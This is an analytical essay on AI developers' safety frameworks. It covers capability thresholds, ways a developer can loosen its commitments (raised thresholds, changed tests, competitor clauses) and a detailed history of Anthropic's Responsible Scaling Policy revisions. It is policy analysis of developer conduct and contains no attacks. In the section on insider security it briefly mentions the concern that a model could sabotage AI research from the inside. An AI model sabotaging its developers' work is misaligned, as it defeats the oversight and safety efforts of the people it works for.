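# Ratchet rules for AI capability thresholds: stopping developers from loosening safety commitments that already apply

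## What is a capability threshold, and when is a system covered by one?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the model's developer has promised to take extra precautions. The most common thresholds cover helping people make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. A developer sets out its thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that links each dangerous capability to tests, safeguards and decisions about releasing the model or training it further. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

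The companies that write these frameworks can also rewrite them, even just as a new model is about to trigger an expensive safeguard. Whether a rule should stop them depends a good deal on how thresholds work in practice.

### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that researches the safety of advanced AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed with a beta version late that year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include both companies.

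On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and their text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains the change and its reasons. The text does not prohibit changes that loosen the approach. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but added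 that they would have to be "accompanied by other regulatory measures".

The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. IBM and Samsung had issued similar documents, which METR did not count. The December 2025 edition lists the same twelve developers and compares their frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's did not), eight gave conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

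Lawmakers in the European Union and California have since built on these documents, but they still let developers choose their own thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it defines and assesses its thresholds.

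### The if-then structure

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further training if they are not ready. Part of the attraction is that people can agree to this while disagreeing about when, or whether, the capability will arrive. If it arrives next year, real safeguards will be required then, and if it never arrives, the developer will have to do little beyond some testing.

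Most frameworks apply two thresholds in sequence, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. The first, the capability threshold, determines whether the model needs extra safeguards. The second determines whether the risk that remains with those safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or train it further.

Suppose a developer is training a model called M. Under the developer's framework, M reaches a threshold if it can give a person with an undergraduate science degree enough help to have a substantial chance of producing a known biological weapon. Nobody can test for this directly, since the experiment would involve making the weapon. The developer has to use substitute tests, and it starts with one that takes few resources to run.

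In March it gives M an automated exam on laboratory troubleshooting. The framework has an alert score of 60 per cent (all figures here are invented). M scores 41, and training continues. In June a later version of M scores 74.

This does not yet show that M has crossed the threshold. The exam is much easier than the task that worries people, which is coaching a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that fails the exam is unlikely to be able to do that task, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. M might have memorised similar questions from its training data. Testing can also underestimate a model, which may do far better with different prompts or with access to tools.

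So the developer runs a slower study. Forty volunteers without laboratory experience attempt the hardest steps of the process with a harmless organism. Half of them have M to help, and half have only a search engine and textbooks. The group with M does better, by a margin that could be luck. In August the company's safety committee concludes that it cannot show M to be below the threshold. Under this framework that is enough, and M is now a covered system, meaning a model to which the obligation already applies. (OpenAI uses the phrase "covered system" more broadly, for models within the scope of its framework whether or not they have crossed a threshold.)

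Under the "then" half, the developer adds a second AI system that screens M's conversations for weapons content. It also tightens security around M's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because anyone who stole them could run M without the protections. The committee then has to decide whether these measures are good enough for M to go on sale in October. If they aren't, the developer holds it back.

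Frameworks differ in how certain a developer must be that a system has a capability before safeguards are required. The Carnegie Endowment paper explains that a developer can leave a buffer, requiring safeguards once tests suggest the capability is near rather than clearly present.

### Threshold, score, safeguard and coverage line

People can easily use the word "threshold" for several related things at once, which causes problems when one of them changes.

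A capability threshold describes what a model could help someone do. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, which it applied in May 2025, was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, the High level for biology and chemistry, concerns meaningful help to a novice beyond what the tools available in 2021 provide. Because that baseline is part of the threshold, changing it to the tools of 2026 would mean a model had to be more capable to qualify, even if the rest of the wording stayed the same.

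M's test score of 74 per cent is only evidence about whether it has reached the threshold. A developer that replaces a bad test with a better one has not changed the threshold, although it may detect the capability earlier or later as a result. Real developers also distinguish test results from thresholds. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on several weapons-related test tasks, but it did not claim to know whether the model had reached CBRN-3.

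The safeguard is what the developer must do once the threshold applies. For Claude Opus 4, it was the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, under which Anthropic used more than a hundred security controls and ran classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons content. A company could weaken its safeguards without changing its threshold.

A law's coverage line determines which developers or models the law applies to. Legislators base it on things they can count, such as the computing power used in training or the developer's revenue. Computing power is a rough guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a small model may have harmful capabilities while a large one has only benign ones, and recommends computing power as a first filter at best. M could therefore stay above a coverage line without ever reaching a capability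 threshold. If legislators raise the coverage line, the law stops applying to some developers or models. A developer that raises its own capability threshold is still covered by the law, but fewer of its models need the safeguards.

### What a ratchet rule is

Raising a capability threshold makes a safety standard looser, although "raising a standard" usually means making it stricter. Similarly, raising the income at which a tax begins exempts more people from the tax. In the example of M, the developer edits its framework in September, after the committee's finding and before the release. A model now meets the threshold only if it can take a novice through every step of the process with no other source of help. M and its test results are the same as in August, but the framework no longer requires the developer to apply the safeguards.

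A ratchet rule would block that edit. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. Under a ratchet rule, whoever sets a standard may tighten it at any time but may loosen it only under stated conditions, or never. Environmental and energy lawyers call these anti-backsliding rules. A ratchet rule for capability thresholds would let a developer lower a threshold or add a safeguard at any time, but would bar the developer from raising a threshold in order to release a model that the threshold already covers.

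Such a rule would restrict changes to the threshold but need not restrict new findings about the model. If a larger study showed that M gives novices no real help, M would no longer be covered, and the threshold would not change. Anthropic reserved this option for Claude Opus 4 in *Activating ASL3 Protections*, writing that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

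### When coverage begins

A rule about models that are "already" covered must specify when coverage begins, and developers' practices suggest several possible points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached three of them in the summer of 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's view that Astra did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

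The failure to rule the capability out thus came 25 days before the confirmed finding and 27 days before release. If a ratchet rule had applied only from release, OpenAI could have raised the threshold at any point in those 27 days without breaking the rule. This does not imply that OpenAI did so. Release would also be an odd starting date for a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical capabilities during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. For the lower level, High, the framework requires security controls during development but safeguards against misuse only before deployment.

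Waiting for a confirmed finding has a different drawback, which is that the period of doubt is likely to be longest for the models a ratchet rule is meant to cover. The simpler tests are better at showing that a model lacks a capability than that it has one, and Anthropic observed in 2025 that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold. That is a fair reason to treat a model as covered once its developer can no longer rule the capability out.

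A developer may also declare a model covered as a precaution. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it was treating the product as High for biology and chemistry and had turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It is less obvious that a ratchet should apply to precautionary declarations, because a developer that knows it can never withdraw one has a reason not to make it.

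It can be hard to tell a precaution from an obligation, as with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic presented the model's ASL-3 protections as erring on the side of caution, under a policy that let it apply a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. But in the same announcement, it said the policy also required the higher standard for any model it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, and it had not made that determination for Opus 4. Anthropic could have dropped a voluntary precaution at any time, but this requirement obliged it to apply the protections as soon as it was in doubt.

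In all of these cases, the developer decides when it has reached a conclusion, and outsiders learn the date if the developer chooses to publish it. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion about Astra the previous night.

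## How can a developer loosen a commitment without breaking it?

Safety frameworks let developers update them, so a developer can weaken a commitment before having to act on it and still follow its own rules. The most obvious way is to raise a capability threshold, but there are at least seven others.

Suppose a framework contains the following commitment (the wording and the figures are invented). If a model scores 50 per cent or more on a screening test for biological weapons, and the developer cannot rule out that it would help a novice make one, the developer will not release it until a filter blocks at least 95 per cent of weapons-related requests. A new model, N, scores 62 per cent. The developer has no other evidence that would rule the capability out, and its filter blocks only 80 per cent of the requests, so it has to hold N back. Any one of these changes would let it release N the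 same day:

| Route | What the developer does | Why the hold on N ends |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Changes 50 per cent to 70 | 62 is now below the threshold |
| Replace the number with a phrase | Changes "50 per cent or more" to "a very high score" | The developer decides that 62 is not very high |
| Change the test or the standard of proof | Changes "cannot rule out" to "has shown" | Nobody has shown that N helps novices |
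| Narrow the scope | Applies the commitment only to releases to the general public | N goes to business customers |
| Drop the risk category | Deletes biological weapons from the framework | The score no longer triggers anything |
| Weaken the safeguard | Changes 95 per cent to 80 | The existing filter is good enough |
| Turn "will" into "may" | Changes "will not release" to "may delay release" | The developer chooses not to delay |
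| Invoke a competitor clause | Points to a rival's similar model with a weaker filter | The clause allows a weaker filter |

A rule that only prohibited raising the threshold would block the change from 50 to 70 per cent but none of the other seven. Five of those leave the 50 per cent figure in the framework. To argue that replacing the number with "a very high score" raises the threshold in substance, a regulator would have to show that a model now needs to be more capable to qualify, and the phrase is too vague to compare with 50 per cent.

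### Changes that take a model out of coverage

Raising a numerical threshold, say from 50 to 70, is the easiest change to spot, because anyone can compare the two versions of the framework. But most real thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, so readers usually have to judge whether a model must be more capable to meet the new description.

When a developer replaces a number in a threshold with a phrase, outsiders can see the edit but can no longer check whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anyone who knows that a model scored 62 per cent can tell that it passed a threshold of 50, but only the developer can decide whether 62 is "very high". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers' frameworks changed between versions, gives the example of Google DeepMind, which removed a reference to a doubling in speed from its threshold for accelerating AI research.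 A developer may have good reason to make such an edit. A score of 50 per cent is weaker evidence of capability once models have seen similar questions in training, and a developer that has written the number into its framework has to keep using a poor measure until it revises the text.

A developer can also keep the threshold the same and change the test. If model N scores 44 per cent on a harder exam, below the unchanged pass mark, the commitment no longer covers it. Developers often describe their tests in the reports they publish with each model rather than in the framework, so someone comparing two versions of the framework might find no difference.

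A developer can loosen a commitment by changing its standard of proof. If the standard is "cannot rule out", doubt about N keeps it off the market. Changing the standard to "has shown" lets the developer sell N while the doubt remains, though an outsider would see only two or three words change.

Even when a commitment's wording stays the same, the developer has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, because it believed it could rule out the need for them. One objection was that AI models were already outscoring expert virologists on some of the best proxy tests, so a lower score than Opus 4's was weak evidence that Sonnet 4 would not help an amateur, especially one with the resources to get more out of the model. In Anthropic's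 defence, it had meant the threshold to trigger early, which left some room for error, and it had published more of its reasoning than competitors whose models raised the same doubt. A ratchet rule that froze the words "cannot rule out" would not have settled how much evidence was enough.

A developer can narrow a commitment's scope by redefining which models or kinds of release it applies to. For example, it might exempt models adapted from older ones, or models that only its own staff use. Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as fixing the scope of a commitment, so that deleting an item is a real change, and a list that begins with "such as" as an illustration. Outsiders can compare the definitions, but they may never learn that an exempted model exists if it is for internal use.

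Dropping a risk category removes its test, threshold and safeguard together. Naver, the South Korean internet company, did something close to this in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) had two categories, misuse and "loss of control", by which it meant AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". To watch for loss of control, Naver aimed to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, and sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. It suggested using computing power as an indicator of performance.

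Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) has no loss-of-control category, quarterly cycle or sixfold trigger. The company also softened the strictest instruction in its risk table. The 2024 table prohibited deploying special-purpose systems with a high need for guardrails. The 2026 table instead calls for assessing the impact of the highest-risk services before launch and continuing to evaluate them afterwards.

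The sixfold rise was a crude trigger for testing, not a capability threshold. Naver says it rewrote the framework because its services now combine several models, and the same model can pose different risks in different services. That is a reasonable argument for reviewing services, but it does not explain why the company stopped tracking loss of control. In the new document, Naver writes that it has built on the misuse risks in the old one, and it never mentions the loss-of-control category. The company was more open about the trigger, announcing in a press release quoted by Zhu that it was replacing a single performance-based criterion with several others. Still, the old trigger let an outsider with a good estimate of Naver's computing power work out when an early evaluation was due, and the new framework has no equivalent.

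### Changes that leave the model covered

If the developer lowers the filter's target from 95 to 80 per cent, N is still a covered system. The developer could truthfully announce that N had met the threshold and that every required safeguard was in place. A reader who checked only the thresholds would see no change, and one who noticed the new target would still be unable to measure the filter. A developer can also weaken the consequence of crossing a threshold without changing the threshold itself. Zhu records that Meta's 2026 revision replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its High level.

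A developer can greatly loosen a commitment by changing one word, "will", to "may", because the whole procedure stays in place but the developer no longer has to follow it. Zhu ranks commitments by their verbs. "Must", "will" and plain statements of what the company does rank highest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend".

Microsoft made an edit of this kind in February 2026. In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), test results and an assessment of outside risk factors "then inform" the decision on whether a model has a dangerous capability. In the 2026 version, they "may also inform" it. The practical effect is probably slight, since Microsoft still bases each model's risk rating on its assessment. But a reader would have to compare the two versions to find the edit, because the nearest entry in the change log is "Other edits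 and additions for clarity and transparency".

In the same revision, Microsoft made its reviews less frequent. It had promised to explicitly discuss how the framework might need to improve every six months, and it now promises to do so at least every twelve months. The change doesn't directly exempt any model from a safeguard, but a weak threshold or an outdated test could stay in place for longer. In its change log, Microsoft describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that reviews became less frequent. The EU's Code of Practice requires a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft replaced its own stricter schedule with the legal minimum.

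The change to testing may matter more. Microsoft used to repeat its in-depth capability assessments at least every six months. It now repeats them only if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, although it still runs a lighter screening every six months.

Microsoft also changed which models it screens. The 2025 version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any the company expected to have frontier capabilities. The 2026 version covers the models that fall under laws such as the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53. This may bring in more models for now, because the EU's coverage line is lower than Microsoft's old one. But if legislators raise a coverage line, Microsoft's framework could apply to fewer models without the company editing it.

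The revision also tightened some commitments. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its risk categories, though it has not yet set thresholds for either, and promised to publish material revisions within 30 days. A developer can accurately describe the tighter commitments in its announcement even when the same revision loosens others.

Zhu also counts changes to who is responsible for a commitment and to what the developer will publish. Neither change would release N, but if the developer had stopped promising to publish its test results, outsiders would not know that N had scored 62 per cent.

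### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. The developer can use the clause without editing its framework, so a rule about amendments would not apply. Outsiders learn of it only if the developer announces it or someone notices that the safeguards are weaker.

The reasoning behind these clauses depends on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in a baseline without it. The baseline might be a world with no AI models, the tools available in a particular year, or the company's own previous model. In a competitor clause, it is a rival's product. Marginal risk is easier to estimate than the total risk of a catastrophe, and other industries commonly use it. European transport regulators, for example, require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

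*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for that capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" the release and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

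Under a clause in the policy then in force, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world. The reason was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it lowered its requirements, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It did not promise to stay ahead of the rival. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

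The other three companies put the comparison into their thresholds or assessments. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies could each keep the other below the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download, and it kept that wording in 2026. Amazon's thresholds refer to help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", a phrase that might cover other companies' models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks.

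There is a sensible argument for such clauses. If a terrorist can already download a rival's model that has no filter, the filter on N may do little to stop an attack. It also costs money and probably turns away some legitimate scientists. A developer that holds N back may also lose customers to the less careful company. None of the frameworks states this commercial reason, although Williams and colleagues think it may be one of the companies' concerns. They also point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers. A written exception that the developer must announce when using, like OpenAI's, is at least more transparent than an unannounced edit to the framework.

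The argument only works if the developer can show that its rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably show any of this. Anthropic could not determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it would know far less about a competitor's model. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and others are hard to compare because two techniques may give the same protection. A company under commercial pressure is also likely to judge its own safeguards generously and its competitor's harshly.

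Whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, it stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. This is most plausible when the rival's model is well known and free to download. If it is obscure or hard to run, attackers might use the developer's more famous product instead. For accidents such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models, so every company that lowers its safeguards adds to it. Each such company also adds to the risk of losing control of a system. If one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, a second like it nearly doubles the total.

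Competitor clauses at several companies could also trigger one another. Suppose companies A, B and C have filters that block 95, 90 and 85 per cent of weapons-related requests (these figures are also invented), and each has a clause that requires it to stay more protective than the rival it cites. Company D then releases a comparable model with a filter that blocks 50 per cent. C cites D and drops to 55, B cites C and drops to 60, and A cites B and drops to 65. Every company has met its condition, but the three filters now let through 35 to 45 per cent of the requests, up from 5 to 15 per cent. If D weakens its filter, the others can weaken theirs again.

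Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the rest. They also describe a slower version, in which each company accepts an increase in risk that seems too small to matter. If six companies in turn each raised the total risk by 5 per cent, it would rise by 34 per cent overall. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of similar "risk creep".

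Williams and colleagues describe no case of a company using its clause, but the clauses they reproduce do not require a company to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

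## How has Anthropic changed its thresholds and commitments?

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, more than any other developer has of its own framework. Its record is also the easiest to check, because it keeps the old versions online and, as Zhu found, is the only developer to publish redlines (marked-up copies that show every textual change between two versions). Several of the criticisms below could not be made without documents that Anthropic released.

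Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, has a changelog that goes back to the first. These are the main changes, though the direction of some is open to argument:

| Version | Loosened or removed | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | (first version) | (first version) |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | General promise to pause; one trigger for ASL-3; testing every three months | Threshold for AI research; duty to argue that a model is well below each threshold |
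| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Promise to define the next safety level in advance | Higher thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Security against skilled insiders | First redline |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause whatever rivals do | Risk Reports, safety roadmap, external review |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Harder reading of the AI research threshold | Statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
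| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Nothing listed | More power for Anthropic's oversight trust |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | More help needed to meet the higher weapons threshold | Less damage needed to meet it |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold again; fewer staff see full reports | Duty to disclose redactions |

### The first promises

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to train them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Version 2.0 had a softer provision, under which Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could approve quicker or simpler stopgap measures, provided they gave the same level of assurance.

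Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This was partly true, because version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause. Once one model required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would not train another of equal or greater capability until that security was in place, and would pause any training run that reached the first model's capability. But in 2024 the company dropped the general rule that missing safeguards meant a pause, and could now use a substitute that its own executives judged to be as good.

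Version 2.0 also removed a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. Version 1.0 required them for any model that reached a set level of "autonomous replication and adaption", roughly the ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Under version 2.0, reaching that level only prompted further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the change, explaining that it had chosen the trigger when it still understood the threats poorly and no longer thought such a model needed ASL-3 safeguards.

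Two of the other changes relaxed rules that Anthropic had fallen short of. On its policy updates page, the company admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold that the old policy mentioned. The new policy has no fixed buffer. Anthropic's reasons were plausible, since rushed tests are often bad and nobody knew how to measure the buffer. Outsiders would probably not have learned of either lapse if the company had kept quiet. The same revision also made one requirement stricter, since passing a list of tests chosen in advance was no longer enough and Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

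Anthropic's other early promise was to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed a model at the current one, so that it would know what to look for before building something more dangerous. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. It argued that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise would have mattered 52 days later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

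At the time of that release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. After Anthropic responded, the newsletter added that a redline linked from the company's version-history page did discuss the change, although the page did not highlight it. The page's entry for version 2.1 still includes the new promise to reconsider thresholds but omits the promise it replaced.

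The practical loss was smaller than it first appears, because Anthropic also specified in version 2.1 which capabilities would require more than ASL-3 safeguards. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split its AI research threshold into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had therefore described the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, but it was no longer bound to have tests for them ready.

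### Security against insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which specifies the thieves it must protect a model's weights from. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic could now meet the standard even if a skilled employee acting alone could steal the weights.

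This change weakened only the safeguard, so a ratchet rule that covered only thresholds would not have applied to it, even though the change affected the first model to need the standard.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The danger at this threshold comes from many people using a model without its protections, and it considers this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the filters) than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they add little to the risk. The standard also applied to models that could automate entry-level AI research, but there the company's main worry was a model sabotaging its work from the inside, which doesn't require theft.

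The argument about sabotage is sound as far as it goes, but the one about weapons is weaker. A thief who put the weights online would give everyone an unfiltered model, and Anthropic could not recall it the way it can patch a jailbreak. The number of possible thieves may therefore matter less than what one of them does with the weights. However, some employees need access to the weights, and it is difficult to protect a model from them. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a non-binding plan that included an insider-threat programme and strict limits on access to weights, and version 2.2 did not cancel those measures.

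The more obvious objection is that Anthropic made the standard easier to meet when it was about to apply it for the first time. Anthropic did not say in its explanation whether it could have met the old standard. But the timing does not prove a motive, because a company preparing to use a rule for the first time is also likely to notice which parts make no sense. Anthropic published its reasons and a redline, although it called the revision "minor".

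Whether a ratchet rule would have blocked the change depends on when Anthropic became unable to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. If that happened before 14 May, Opus 4 was already a covered system when the company weakened the safeguard. If it happened in the following eight days, the company weakened the safeguard shortly before Opus 4 became a covered system.

### The end of the unilateral pause

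Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite that omits the remaining promise to pause training and a promise to delete a model's weights in some security cases. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

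A promise to delay remains, but the conditions are narrow. It applies only to a "highly capable" model, which means one that has passed the threshold for automated AI research. Suppose Anthropic had such a model and could not show that the weights were safe from a hostile state. Under the current text, its obligations would depend on its competitors:

- If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, it would have to delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
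- If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, could make that argument, it would have to delay until its own safety measures were at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor was close behind with poor safeguards, it would not have to delay at all.

The third case probably worries people most. Anthropic has not promised to stop in that case, though it could still choose to, and it writes in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover.

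Version 2.2 also treated doubt about whether a model was dangerous as a reason to apply the safeguards. Under version 3.0, the duty to delay requires clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic has no such duty when it is unsure what they are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The competitor clause in version 2.2 was an exception that Anthropic would have had to invoke, whereas a careless rival close behind now removes the duty automatically.

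The two weapons thresholds no longer carry any commitment to delay. For the lower one, which concerns help to people with basic technical training, Anthropic instead promises to keep its ASL-3 protections and to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". This is a small, self-imposed ratchet rule. It covers the strength of the safeguards but not the wording of the threshold, and Anthropic can revise the document that contains it.

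#### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, which Zhu quotes, it said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels" and to make "more realistic unilateral commitments".

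Anthropic also had trouble measuring the capabilities that would trigger its commitments. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said it had found that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

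A strict commitment to pause can make a company's judgements about dangerous capabilities less honest. The people making them know that finding such a capability would halt their company's work, so they are under pressure to declare it absent when the evidence is ambiguous. Now that the pause commitment is gone, the company has less to lose by admitting that a model may be dangerous, but only because the admission no longer requires it to stop work. Another solution is to have someone outside the company make the judgement, and Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that third-party governance of all the leading developers would probably be the best arrangement.

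The collective action argument is serious, but it does not fully explain the timing. The competitor clause in version 2.2 already gave Anthropic a way out if a less careful rival pulled ahead, so the company could have kept the promise to pause until that happened. The best reply is that withdrawing a promise early is more honest than breaking it under pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes roughly this view, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. But it warns that other companies may use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

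#### What Anthropic added

Anthropic has added a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect some of Anthropic's directors. Each report must also describe any notable changes to safeguards since the last one, so readers can follow changes in practice as well as in the policy text.

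External reviewers must see a Risk Report when it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. Version 3.2 strengthened this part of the policy by letting the Trust request a review at any time and requiring it to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction, but the company is now only required to share the full report with 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to share with a growing workforce.

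The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making the goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. This is close to a ratchet rule, but "strive" leaves the company a lot of room to weaken the goals. In the roadmap's revision log, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years, though it still planned to complete the first phase of that work. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a goal like this was a bad idea or was just difficult to achieve.

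GovAI considers the reports and the roadmap valuable for transparency, but says they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. They make it easier to find out what the company is doing, whereas the old promises, if kept, would have limited what it could do.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Since version 3.0, the commitments to delay and the duty to obtain external review have both depended on one threshold. If Anthropic raises it, both begin later. The company has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026.

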